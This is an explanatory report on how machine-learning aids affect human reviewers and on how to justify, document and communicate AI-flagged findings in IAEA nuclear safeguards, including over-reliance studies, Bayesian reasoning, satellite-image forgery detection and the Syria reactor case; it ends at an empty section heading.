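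The second was to change the instructions. Telling people to watch for missed targets did little: they found only about 30% of them. It worked better to tell people that the pictures without a target mattered most. They then found 51%, 36% and 38% of the missed targets at the three accuracy levels, compared with 28%, 20% and 30% in experiment 4's general condition. They seem to have treated an unmarked picture as something they had to confirm. When inspectors audit a sample of discarded footage, a supervisor could ask them to "confirm that the hall is empty" instead of warning them that the software sometimes misses casks.

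These percentages can't predict how inspectors will perform. Participants earned two dollars, got no feedback and had little reason to try hard. Some saw only four errors of each type. Inspectors have much more at stake, but they also look for far rarer events, and people are known to miss rare targets. The gap between false positives and missed targets is more likely to appear among inspectors too, because they can check a box faster than they can search a whole picture.

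### Cooling towers and expertise

Sandia's second task used photographs of real structures. Participants had to say whether a picture contained a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide concrete tower with a narrow waist found at many power plants. Other pictures showed smokestacks, windmills or plumes of steam. Participants worked either without an aid or with one that was right 80% of the time.

*Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, compares how novices and experts performed with an aid that marked towers in pictures. Online participants, whom the researchers treated as novices, gained the most accuracy when the aid correctly marked a tower, but when it was wrong, they did worse than novices who had no aid. A novice who isn't sure what the right shape looks like has no good way to reject a box around the wrong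 tower. Nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia's staff also benefited from correct outputs, and wrong ones did not make them less accurate. According to the abstract, novices relied on the aid more than experts did for the most challenging pictures.

The paper says only that the group of experts was small, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Another Sandia study, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, warns that inaccurate suggestions can impair analysts' decisions about whether documents are classified.

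Medical research gives the cooling-tower result some support. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians resisted incorrect AI explanations, while plausible ones could lead non-experts to the wrong answer. Xu, one of the researchers, explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion. The people who deferred to the AI most also performed worst on the task without it.

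Expertise also varies by task, even within one job. Gastelum and colleagues expect safeguards staff to behave more like novices when they assess unfamiliar equipment. An inspector who has monitored fuel ponds for 20 years may be a novice with process data from a reprocessing plant. An organisation should therefore decide separately for each task how much help and checking a reviewer needs. Because the results for letters and towers differed, *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* recommends testing a tool's effects in the setting where people will use it.

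### Better decisions and greater confidence

Reviewers who like an explanation may feel more confident in their decisions without making better ones. In a hypothetical trial, inspectors judge 120 flags, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags accepted (out of 100) | 85 | 95 |
| Wrong flags accepted (out of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions (out of 120) | 97 | 103 |
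| Average confidence (out of 10) | 6 | 8 |

The explanations made inspectors more confident and more accurate overall, but also led them to accept 50% more wrong flags. If accepting a wrong flag means questioning a State about something that never happened, the harm from these extra errors could outweigh the overall gain in accuracy. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* similarly argues that average gains can hide rare but severe failures.

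A trial should therefore report decisions on correct and wrong outputs separately. It should also measure how reviewers perform without the model, because only that comparison can reveal over-reliance. If reviewers accept 40% of wrong flags when they see no explanation, a trial needs about 95 wrong flags with explanations and 95 without to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 60%. It needs more if a few reviewers supply all the answers. A satisfaction survey is much cheaper, but it covers only the last row of the table.

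Some explanations seem to produce well-placed trust. *How do visual explanations foster end users' appropriate trust in machine learning?* (2020) tested explanations that show a classifier's relevant training examples. The 33 participants, who took part in person, trusted the classifier appropriately when they had an explanation. The study is small, but it supports showing reviewers similar pictures, which they can compare for themselves.

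### Heat maps against an ideal explanation

Heat maps are harder to use, even for people who know something about AI. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave 43 people with some machine-learning experience two tasks involving models that detect trains and buses. In one, people chose which of two models was more likely to be right about a picture. One model had been trained on mislabelled pictures and mostly detected cars. In the other task, people predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer.

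Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw maps from Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, a smoothed kind of saliency map. Another group saw an "ideal" map, which the researchers drew using simple rules to point strongly to the right answer. The table gives the average accuracy of participants who had maps throughout and of those who had none.

| Explanation | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
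|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Ideal map | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant. With only about six people in each group, the study could have missed a useful improvement, so it doesn't show that heat maps are useless. More tellingly, people with the ideal map still chose the wrong model about a quarter of the time, even though the difference between the two models' maps always indicated the right choice. They had to work out what the colours meant, and they reached very different conclusions.

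The maps may also have distracted people. In the blurring task, if the model had found no train or bus in the original picture, blurring did not change its answer. Five in six people without maps mentioned this pattern, compared with one in eight who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Many people who had maps throughout just read each map and drew a conclusion from it.

The ideal map helped people describe one model's tendency to mistake cars for trains and buses, but didn't significantly improve their choices. So an inspector who can describe what a heat map shows may still be unable to decide whether a flag is right. If a team shows a map at all, it should add a sentence saying what to check, such as "look for lifting lugs in the bright area, then check the rest of the picture".

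### How many reasons to show

More detail in an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Sage Advice?*, Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021) asked 200 online participants to judge whether each of 80 emails was spam, as half of them were. Each email appeared with a model's answer and either no explanation or three or seven features, such as spelling errors or a link, ranked by importance using SHAP. Every participant saw all the formats at different points, with the features shown as a graph or a table. The model was right 50% of the time for one group and 88% of the time for the other.

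The explanations did not make people more accurate overall, and showing them as a graph or a table made no difference. People answered faster without an explanation than with the seven-feature table. When the model missed a spam email, people given more information were more likely to agree with it, especially in the 88% group. However, that group was better than the other at catching ordinary emails the model had wrongly called spam. Sandia's letter search showed no such clear benefit, so the effect of a more accurate model probably depends on the task.

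The experiment created errors by reversing the model's answer without changing the features, so the reasons shown supported the opposite conclusion. People were still more likely to agree when the list of reasons was longer. A real model's mistakes would usually come with reasons that fit them better. The evidence is also limited, because each person in the 88% group saw only one missed spam email in each format.

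Participants also answered questions about how much they trusted automation. Those with low trust took longer to decide, but they were no less likely to agree with the model. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a sceptical inspector will catch more errors.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, found a similar problem when people worked with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. This is a serious objection to relying on explanations to catch a model's mistakes, at least when reviewers have no other way to check the answer.

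### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

A more direct remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways of doing this: people had to request the AI's advice, wait for it, or make their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An organisation that chooses the review screen inspectors prefer could therefore choose one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

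*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the designs were most helpful to people who already tended to reason things through. It describes a similar effect in an experiment at Beijing Normal University with 1,000 students who used ChatGPT. Inspectors may be more inclined to think carefully than the average participant, but they may not be when they are tired after reviewing a month's footage.

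Software can also draw attention to something without proposing an answer. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes a chess study that compared signals telling players to pay attention with signals recommending a move. Expert players made far better use of the attention signals. Players who followed a recommended move tended to do worse afterwards, even though the recommendations were highly accurate. Chess has little in common with safeguards, but the second result suggests that an analyst who accepts a model's interpretation without understanding it may plan the follow-up poorly. For experienced reviewers, a box marked "check this area" may be better than one marked "cask".

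### Designing the review screen

For surveillance images, the simplest design shows the inspector the picture first, without a box or score. The inspector records "cask", "no cask" or "unsure", and then the software reveals the box. At an extra 20 seconds per image, this would add 66 minutes for the 198 flags in the earlier example. Mixing in some unflagged images would make the first judgement more meaningful, because the inspector couldn't assume that every picture contained something. At a border, the officer could use the cargo papers to write down the expected isotope before seeing the model's answer. When an alarm is too urgent for that, the service should rely on fixed rules and a second measurement.

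Reviewers should see the model's confidence score only after making their own first judgement, if at all. Matzen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people agreed more with a model that reported high confidence. A score of 0.95 could therefore discourage a reviewer from making the check that would reveal a mistake. If nobody has compared the scores with actual results, the screen should show only that the image passed the threshold. The exception is a marginal flag, where the reviewer should also see how narrowly it passed. For the lorry in the border example, "21 fewer counts would have cleared it" is more useful than a score of 0.90.

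Two or three reasons are a sensible limit, and the reviewer should be able to check each one. An inspector can check "cylinder about five metres tall, hanging from the crane" against the picture, but not "feature 212, +0.14". The screen could also show the strongest reason against the flag, such as a maintenance notice for that night. None of these experiments tested showing a reason against the flag, so the organisation should try it with its own reviewers first. The full list of features can go on a second page for specialists.

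Error rates are easier to understand as counts. At the stricter threshold, the cask model classified 9,965 of 10,000 test images correctly, which makes it 99.65% accurate. A model that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate, because only 20 images showed a cask. The inspector needs two other figures:

- Of the 45 images the model flagged, 15 showed a cask.
- Of the 20 images that showed a cask, the model missed five.

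These sentences also avoid the terms "false positive" and "false negative", which are easy to confuse. The sentences should also include the source of the test images. The argument for using counts here is based on the arithmetic, because none of these experiments compared counts with percentages.

The screen also needs wording for footage in which the model found nothing. A green tick or "clear" would suggest that somebody had checked the footage. A more accurate, though less reassuring, label would be "The software marked nothing here, and nobody has reviewed this footage."

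### One attribution rewritten for a diplomat

A diplomat needs to be able to repeat an explanation correctly in a meeting without a specialist present. In the earlier tank example, liquid left tank 1 but did not reach tank 2. Suppose the software produces this explanation, using a normal transfer as its reference:

> Score 0.90 (threshold 0.80). SHAP: tank 2 level +0.85, tank 1 level 0.00.

Once an inspector has checked the readings, the Agency could give the diplomat this paragraph, in which the date and the counts are also invented:

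> On the night of 14 March, instruments at the plant recorded 50 litres of liquid leaving one tank. The liquid should have flowed into a second tank, but the level there did not rise. Software that compares the readings flagged the difference, and an inspector has confirmed it from the original records. Over the past year, the software flagged 40 such differences at the plant. Faulty gauges or late records explained 38 of them. The other two, including this one, are still unexplained. The Agency has asked the operator for the valve records to help find the cause of this one.

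The rewrite removes the 0.85 because a diplomat could easily take it for an 85% chance that somebody diverted material. It gives both readings and the mismatch between them, which an engineer from the State can check. It mentions the software so that nobody who learns of its role later thinks the Agency hid it, but it bases the statement about the liquid on the instruments and the inspector.

The paragraph also avoids "missing" and "suspicious" because the readings could have an innocent cause. Short sentences with ordinary verbs are more likely to be translated accurately than sentences that use "anomaly" or "flag", which may sound like an accusation in another language.

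Before sending the paragraph, the writer should show it to a colleague who hasn't seen the file and ask what happened, what a person has checked and what remains unknown. If the colleague says that material has disappeared, they have read too much into the paragraph. If they say there is a 95% chance of an innocent cause, they have mistaken the 38 out of 40 for a forecast. The count describes past alerts, and someone who wanted to remove material might try to make the removal look like another faulty gauge. If colleagues keep reading the count as a forecast, the writer should add that the earlier cases do not explain this one.

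## Justifying a flagged result

A paragraph like the diplomat's needs a supporting file that someone else can use to check it, possibly years later. That file is harder to write for a satellite image than for two tanks, because inspectors may have no right to visit the site shown and the State may never explain what the image shows.

In change detection, a model compares satellite images of the same place taken at different times and marks what has changed. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2024) explains that the IAEA uses this method to compare what is on the ground with what a State has declared. In an invented example, a model compares images from 3 March and 7 May of the land around a declared research centre. It gives a score of 0.91, above its threshold of 0.80, to a spot beside a river two kilometres outside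 the centre's fence. A building of about 60 by 30 metres has appeared there, and the State has declared nothing at that spot.

### Three separate questions

To show that the model worked as intended, staff have to establish that they ran the authorised version, that the two images lined up, and that the season and viewing angle were within the range covered by the model's tests. They also need to know that the model responded to the building and not to melting snow next to it. A heat map helps only with this last point, and only if the method that produces it has passed its own tests.

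The observation is correct if a building went up at those coordinates between March and May, whether or not the model worked properly. A model that works perfectly can give a wrong answer if the image is forged, and a faulty model can flag a real building by luck.

Whether the building bears on the State's obligations is both a legal and a factual question. A State must declare its nuclear material and give the IAEA design information about its nuclear facilities, but it can build a cold store anywhere. An additional protocol also requires it to describe every building on a nuclear site, so a cold store there could be a gap in the declaration. Timing matters too, because under the current rule, modified Code 3.1, a State must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. An older version let States wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

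### How often such a flag is right

Suppose 1 image in 1,000 shows relevant activity, meaning construction connected with undeclared nuclear work. The model flags 95% of the relevant images and 2% of the others. In 100,000 images, the results would be:

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

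Only 95 of the 2,093 flags are correct, or about 4.5%. The model wrongly flags only 2% of irrelevant images, but there are 999 irrelevant images for each relevant one, so false flags far outnumber correct ones.

For simplicity, this example treats all 1,998 wrong flags as real new buildings unrelated to nuclear work, such as barns and warehouses. An analyst who looks at the picture and sees a new building has answered the second question, but the figure stays at 4.5%. If half the wrong flags were shadows or clouds instead, checking the pictures would remove those and raise the figure to about 8.7%.

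A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a city where 5% of homes have lead hazards. A model that is right about 30% of the homes it picks is six times better than random inspection, even though 70% of its picks are wrong. The satellite flag raises the probability from 0.1% to 4.5%, which is a good reason to investigate further but very weak grounds for an accusation.

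### Adding a second source

Odds make it easier to add evidence. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 to 999. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence would appear if the activity were relevant, divided by how often it would appear if it weren't. For the flag, that is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/999 by this ratio gives 47.5 / 999, or about 0.048. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, which is again 4.5%.

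Now an analyst finds a trade record that lists radiation-shielding windows for delivery to the same address. Suppose the analysts judge that they would find such a record for 40% of undeclared nuclear buildings and 2% of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is 20, and the odds become 0.048 × 20 ≈ 0.95, a probability of about 49%.

The 40% and the 2% are judgements, and the way the analyst searched can make them misleading. If the analyst looked through 30 databases, each with a 2% chance of an innocent match, the chance of at least one innocent match is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The likelihood ratio is then at most about 2.2. The file therefore has to list the searches that found nothing.

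Evidence can also lower the odds. Suppose a thermal image shows no heat from the building, and the analysts would expect this result for 60% of undeclared nuclear buildings and 90% of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.67, which lowers the probability from 49% to 39%. An analyst who counts only the evidence that raises the probability can reach almost any figure.

### A second tool on the same image

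The multiplication is valid only if the sources' errors are independent. Suppose the team runs a second change-detection model on the same two images, and it also flags the site. If the second model has the same error rates, someone might multiply by 47.5 again and get 69%.

But the first model's false flags in this example were real barns and warehouses, and the second model will be shown the same buildings. Of the images the first model flagged, the second might flag 98% of the relevant ones and 90% of the others. A second flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.90 ≈ 1.09 and raises the probability from 4.5% to 4.9%. A heat map raises it even less, because it would be just as bright over a barn.

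Parada and colleagues suggest that AI can give an independent assessment to complement an expert's. It can usefully catch a tired analyst's mistake, but it isn't independent in the sense needed here, because the model and the analyst use the same image and anything wrong with it affects both. The test of whether two sources are independent is whether one mistake, or one forger, could have produced both.

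One of the IAEA's past cases shows what more independent evidence looks like. In September 2007, Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. The IAEA later received information that it had been a nuclear reactor, while Syria maintained that it was a missile installation. By the end of October 2007, large-scale clearing had removed or hidden what was left. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) sets out the evidence, which came from analysts and inspectors and includes no mention of machine learning:

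- Commercial images from 2001 to 2007 showed a building with dimensions comparable to those of a North Korean reactor.
- Two governments supplied images of the wreck, in which analysts saw a large central hall, shielding and a spent-fuel pond. The Agency also bought a radar image of its own. Within the limits of its resolution, it was consistent with theirs.
- The river pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria claimed that they supplied a water treatment works, but they had no connection to it until after the bombing.
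- Soil samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria attributed them to the missiles that hit the building, which the Agency thought improbable given the particles' shape and distribution.

The images partly depend on one another, since they all show the same structure and two governments chose which ones to hand over. The pumps and the uranium in the soil are much better corroboration, since misreading a photograph would not explain the uranium.

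### Why nobody knows the real base rate

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and no team could replace it with a measured one, because they would have to know how many undeclared sites exist, including those nobody has found. Parada and colleagues note that nuclear examples are scarce because there are few historical cases, many of the images are sensitive, and a State could take many different routes.

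The rate also depends on why someone bought the image. An image that the IAEA orders after a tip-off is far more likely to show something relevant than one from a sweep of a whole country, so a rate from one kind of search doesn't apply to the other.

The range of plausible answers is very wide, even with the same model and the same trade record:

| Relevant images | After the flag | After the trade record as well |
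|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9% |

The model's error rates are also uncertain. If its false-positive rate on this sort of terrain is 6% instead of 2%, the figures in the middle row become 1.6% and 24%.

The calculation is still worth doing because it lets the team see whether its decision depends on the unknown base rate. Here, the next step in every row is to buy another image and ask the State what the building is for. That is sensible even at 9%, and it would still be wrong to announce an undeclared facility without asking at 91%, so the team can take this step without settling the base rate.

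### Checking that the image is real

All of this assumes that the picture is genuine. On 30 July 2026, Google Earth launched a tool that adds whatever the user describes to a satellite view, and Google withdrew it the next day after protests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) shows a fake Russian missile silo, which its writer made with the tool, beside a real one. DW's *Fact check* (2026) had already reported in March that fabricated satellite images circulated during the war with Iran.

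People are not good at spotting fake satellite images. In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*, Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024) produced fake overhead pictures of a German nuclear power plant from variations of a single image. They then asked four people to sort real and fake pictures of ordinary American land use. The four judged 57% of the best method's fakes to be real and 25% of the real pictures to be fake. They were untrained and the pictures were small, and a professional analyst would probably do better, but image generators have also improved since then.

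Software is good at detecting the kinds of fake images it was trained on, but less reliable on unfamiliar images. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026), also from Oak Ridge, trained five detectors on one collection of real and generated images. On new images from the same sources and generators, the best two were right 99% of the time. When both the sources of the real images and the generators were new, the five scored between 69% and 82%. One of them labeled 46% of the real images fake, which would be a serious problem for an agency that had just started buying images from a new satellite.

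Claims of high accuracy on older collections deserve little weight. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) used about 134,000 images from two such collections, FSI and DM-AER. Arndt and colleagues trained detectors on those two, and the detectors averaged only 60% and 64% on other collections, where guessing would score 50%.

The base rate also matters for forgeries. On unfamiliar images, the best detector caught 72% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of the real ones. If 1 image in 1,000 is forged, about 1% of the detector's alarms are correct. If an unfriendly government supplied the image and analysts put the chance of forgery at 10%, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 3%.

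A forger who wanted to incriminate a State could also add one building to a real image instead of inventing a whole scene. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) reports that detectors weaken when the edited area is under 20% of the picture. The building in this case covers 1,800 square metres, or less than 0.2% of an image one kilometre square. Some tools try to mark the altered pixels, but *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score of a good one trained on an older collection fell from 0.95 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it was tested on the new dataset. Objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture were among the hardest edits to locate. Realistic test material is also scarce. The new dataset contains 30 altered images and 30 real ones, and the researchers had to place many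 of the added objects by hand.

Watermarks are little help, because a forger can choose a tool that doesn't add one. Google claimed that its software could detect a hidden mark in every image from its tool, but according to the Federation, researchers quickly disproved this. ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* suggests that analysts compare the satellite and time given for an image with published data about the satellite's orbit. This catches careless forgers, but others can use the same data to choose a plausible satellite and time.

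The best check is to get another image by a route the forger doesn't control. For the building by the river, the team orders a new image directly from a second company, preferably a radar image, because a forger would then have had to alter two kinds of data at two companies. Buying directly is not a complete safeguard, as the Federation recalls that a Dutch company once sold it a doctored image of Volkel Air Base. But two companies in different countries are much less likely to have altered the same spot in the same way.

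The IAEA has good reason to check anything a government gives it. Parada and colleagues warn that a State could forge images to implicate another State or hide its own activities, and add that the Agency doesn't take third-party information at face value. The Agency made such a check when it bought its own radar image of Dair Alzour.

### What goes in the file

The finished file for the building might contain the following entries.

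| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original data and custody | Both images as the company delivered them, the order numbers, a hash of each file, and a log of everyone who copied or processed them |
| Model and threshold | Version 4.2, locked in January; score 0.91; threshold 0.80, with the reason for choosing it |
| Tests on similar cases | River sites in dry country: found 38 of 40 new buildings, with 7 false flags on 360 other pairs |
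| Explanation and its tests | Heat map over the building; results of the randomisation and deletion tests |
| Innocent alternatives | Cold store, pumping station, laboratory preparing isotopes for hospitals, with the evidence for and against each |
| Independent evidence | Radar image from a second company; trade record; list of searches that found nothing |
| Dissent | One analyst thinks the hospital laboratory is the most likely explanation |
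| Decision | Who decided what, on which date, and which of these items they had seen |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one pixel. A matching hash proves that the image has not changed since it arrived, but not that it was genuine on arrival. Software should also compare the order numbers and coordinates with the archive, because people who expect two lists to match tend to overlook swapped digits. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues saw this with 15 participants in *Human Performance Testing for Cognitive Science-Informed Information Provision for International Nuclear Safeguards*.

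The test results should come from places like the one in the image, even if that leaves few cases. A model that finds 38 of 40 buildings in a test has found 95% of them, but with so few buildings its true detection rate could be from about 83% to 99%. The analyst should also search the rest of the image, since reviewers tend to overlook whatever a model leaves unmarked.

Testing the innocent explanations takes the most work. For each one, the team writes down what it would expect to see if it were true, then looks for it. For example, a cold store would need refrigeration units and a good road for lorries, and a pumping station would need pipes to the river. The IAEA tested Syria's account of the building at Dair Alzour in this way. It compared the building's layout, materials, openings and hatches with what handling missiles would require, and judged that missile assembly, storage or launching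 was unlikely to be the site's purpose.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, has published rules for this kind of record. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate information from assumptions and judgements. They must also assess plausible alternatives, name the signs that would change their minds, and tell readers when two agencies differ significantly. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a separate reference for each judgement, alternative or level of confidence that depends on a source. That rule is worth copying because it lets a reviewer follow the trade record to the one sentence it supports.

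The directives don't bind the IAEA, and they were written for officials advising one government, which may keep its reasons secret. A safeguards file has to withstand scrutiny by 35 governments, some of them hostile to its conclusion. The team should therefore write every page assuming that a sceptical outsider could one day read it, although what the State itself may see is a separate decision.

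### Writing the finding

Congress demanded such standards partly because of a bad estimate from October 2002, in which US agencies judged that Iraq had continuing programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The search after the invasion found no such weapons. A paper from the US National Intelligence University lists the estimate among those that expressed confidence without explaining it.

Directive 203 therefore separates likelihood from confidence, which people often confuse. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and each phrase has a range. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Confidence is how good the basis for the judgement is, so one can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since a reader could take "high confidence" to mean "very probable".

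A weak finding about the building might read:

> AI analysis has confirmed with 91% confidence that the State is building an undeclared nuclear facility. A heat map and a second model corroborate the result.

The 91% is only the model's score. The heat map and the second model add almost nothing, and nobody has established that the building is nuclear or that the State had to declare it. A sounder version would be:

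> We are almost certain, from two companies' images, that a building of about 60 by 30 metres went up beside the river between 3 March and 7 May. A trade record lists radiation-shielding windows for delivery to the same address. The State has declared no nuclear activity there, and it would not have to declare an ordinary building. We do not know what the building is for. Undeclared nuclear work would explain the building and the windows, but so would a laboratory that prepares isotopes for hospitals. One analyst thinks the laboratory is more likely. The rest of us cannot say, because we have no reliable estimate of how common such undeclared work is. A licence from the health ministry or a visit would help to decide between the two explanations. We recommend asking the State about the building. Software first flagged the site, but these findings are based on analysts' own reading of the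 images and the record.

Plausible answers range from 9% to 91%, so "roughly even chance" would suggest far more knowledge than the team has. The finding may look evasive, and Directive 203 does tell analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. But the finding still gives the manager a recommendation that holds across the whole range.

If the State produces a licence and its health ministry confirms it, the team should add a dated entry and leave the old judgement in place. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from earlier ones, and they can't do that if somebody has overwritten the old text.

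The IAEA changed its wording on Syria as its evidence changed. In the first year of the case, the IAEA (2008) said of the building's size only that it was "sufficient to house the equipment needed for a nuclear reactor". By May 2011, it had concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and it named the articles of Syria's agreement that required a declaration. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, called this the Agency's "best assessment", according to UN News' *Syria 'very likely' had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says* (2011). The Agency gave no assessment of three other sites that might have been connected, because it lacked the information. It also noted that absolute proof of a State's compliance is impossible and that it has to draw "reasonable" inferences.

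Confirming the 2011 judgement took 15 years. After a change of government in Syria, inspectors watched the excavation of the site in August 2026. The Agency then reported that the former authorities had failed to declare a reactor under construction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The Board closed the case unanimously on 9 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities* (2026). The judgement was right, but one success can't show whether "very likely" was the best phrase, because the Agency attached no percentage to it and things that are only 60% likely also usually turn out to be true.

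"Consistent with" means only that the evidence is what one would expect if the suspicion were true, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio. A large building by a river is equally consistent with a reactor and a paper mill. The IAEA handled this well when it described the steel in its samples as compatible with nuclear use "but not exclusively so". A writer who uses "consistent with" should also say what else the evidence would fit.

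### How a reviewer can spot a bad justification

A reviewer doesn't need to understand the model to find most of the common faults.

A file may present an explanation as corroboration by listing the flag, the heat map and a language model's summary of the heat map as three pieces of evidence. To check this, the reviewer can set the flag aside and cross out everything else the software derived from the same image. If no other evidence remains, the file contains only a lead.

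A government's briefing and a think tank's report based on it may look like separate sources, which can lead a reviewer to count the same evidence twice. The reviewer should trace each back to whoever first saw or measured what it reports.

If a percentage in a finding matches the model's score, the analyst may have misread the score as a probability. Even a score that somebody has checked can mislead if relevant images are rarer in practice than in the test set. Suppose half the images in a test set were relevant, and 91% of those scoring about 0.91 were relevant. That is a likelihood ratio of about 10. Where only 1 image in 1,000 is relevant, the same score means a probability of about 1%. The reviewer should ask what share of the test images were relevant.

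A flagged result can be stated with more certainty as it moves up to the Board. An analyst writes "possible", and this becomes "likely" in a manager's summary and "confirmed" in the briefing for the Board. The reviewer can compare the three versions and ask what new evidence came in between them.

Sometimes the reasons given for a decision are composed after it was made. Somebody decides to write to the State because of the score, and a colleague later assembles better-sounding reasons. The dates often show this, for example when the letter went out on 2 June and the trade record that supposedly prompted it arrived on 9 June. The reasons may also be missing from the notes made at the time, or every alternative may have been rejected on the same afternoon. The reviewer can ask the person who decided what evidence would have changed their mind, a question that someone who weighed the case can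 usually answer at once.

Evidence found after the team acted can still be good, but the file should record that the team acted on the flag alone on 2 June and found the trade record a week later.

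## What inspected States and affected people can be told

When the IAEA asks the State about the building by the river, officials there will probably ask how the Agency noticed it. The Agency has to give the State reasons, results and conclusions, but neither of the model texts behind its agreements requires it to disclose how it analysed the evidence, whether with a neural network or a human analyst.

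### What the agreements require

Comprehensive safeguards agreements follow a model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Additional protocols follow INFCIRC/540, which the Board approved in May 1997.

| What the IAEA must tell the State | Model text | When |
|---|---|---|
| Results of inspections | INFCIRC/153 | At intervals agreed with the State |
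| Conclusions, including a statement for each area with its own material accounts | INFCIRC/153 | As soon as possible after inspectors verify the inventory and the Agency strikes the balance |
| Reasons for requesting access | INFCIRC/540 | In writing, usually at least 24 hours ahead |
| What it did under the protocol | INFCIRC/540 | Within 60 days |
| Results on a question or inconsistency it raised | INFCIRC/540 | Within 30 days of establishing them |
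| Conclusions under the protocol | INFCIRC/540 | Every year |

Suppose the State has an additional protocol and inspectors take swipe samples at the building on 1 June. By 31 July, the Agency must report to the State what it did there. If the Agency establishes the results on 20 August, it must report them to the State by 19 September. But the protocol sets no limit on how long the Agency may take to establish a result.

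The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) explains that one purpose of access under the protocol is to resolve questions and inconsistencies. The Agency must give the State a chance to clear up a question before drawing any conclusion, and normally before requesting access. If the Board finds that the Agency can't verify that no material has been diverted, the Board must give the State "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it before taking action. The State can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but not this finding, so its main chance to contest the evidence is before the Board acts.

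A few provisions come close to covering the method. The Agency must state the limits of accuracy for any material unaccounted for, so it would have to give an error range for the 4.0 kg in the earlier uranium example. It doesn't have to give anything similar for a classifier's flag. Inspectors may also use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". A State could argue that an untested model doesn't qualify, but the text doesn't specify who must see the demonstration. The State also has to agree before the Agency installs a camera in its fuel hall, but it has no comparable say over the software used to review the pictures in Vienna.

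The Agency may not tell any other State, organisation or person what it learns through a safeguards agreement. It may give specific information only to the Board and to staff who need it, and only as far as necessary. This rules out some explanations that work well inside the Agency. For example, an inspector can compare a flagged picture with similar training pictures, but if the training pictures came from another State's fuel hall, the Agency can't show them to the State it is questioning.

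States themselves wanted some of this secrecy. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) records that the Board, while considering the protocol, asked for strict confidentiality for "the entire verification process" as well as the information States provide.

By mid-1997, according to the same report, the Agency had taken baseline environmental samples at eight enrichment plants and 39 hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. It prepared a report on each facility to discuss with the State. Each report gave the measurements, compared them with declared operations and listed any inconsistencies. The Agency could follow this precedent when a model flags a result, by giving the State the readings or images and showing where they conflict with the State's declaration.

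### What each side fears

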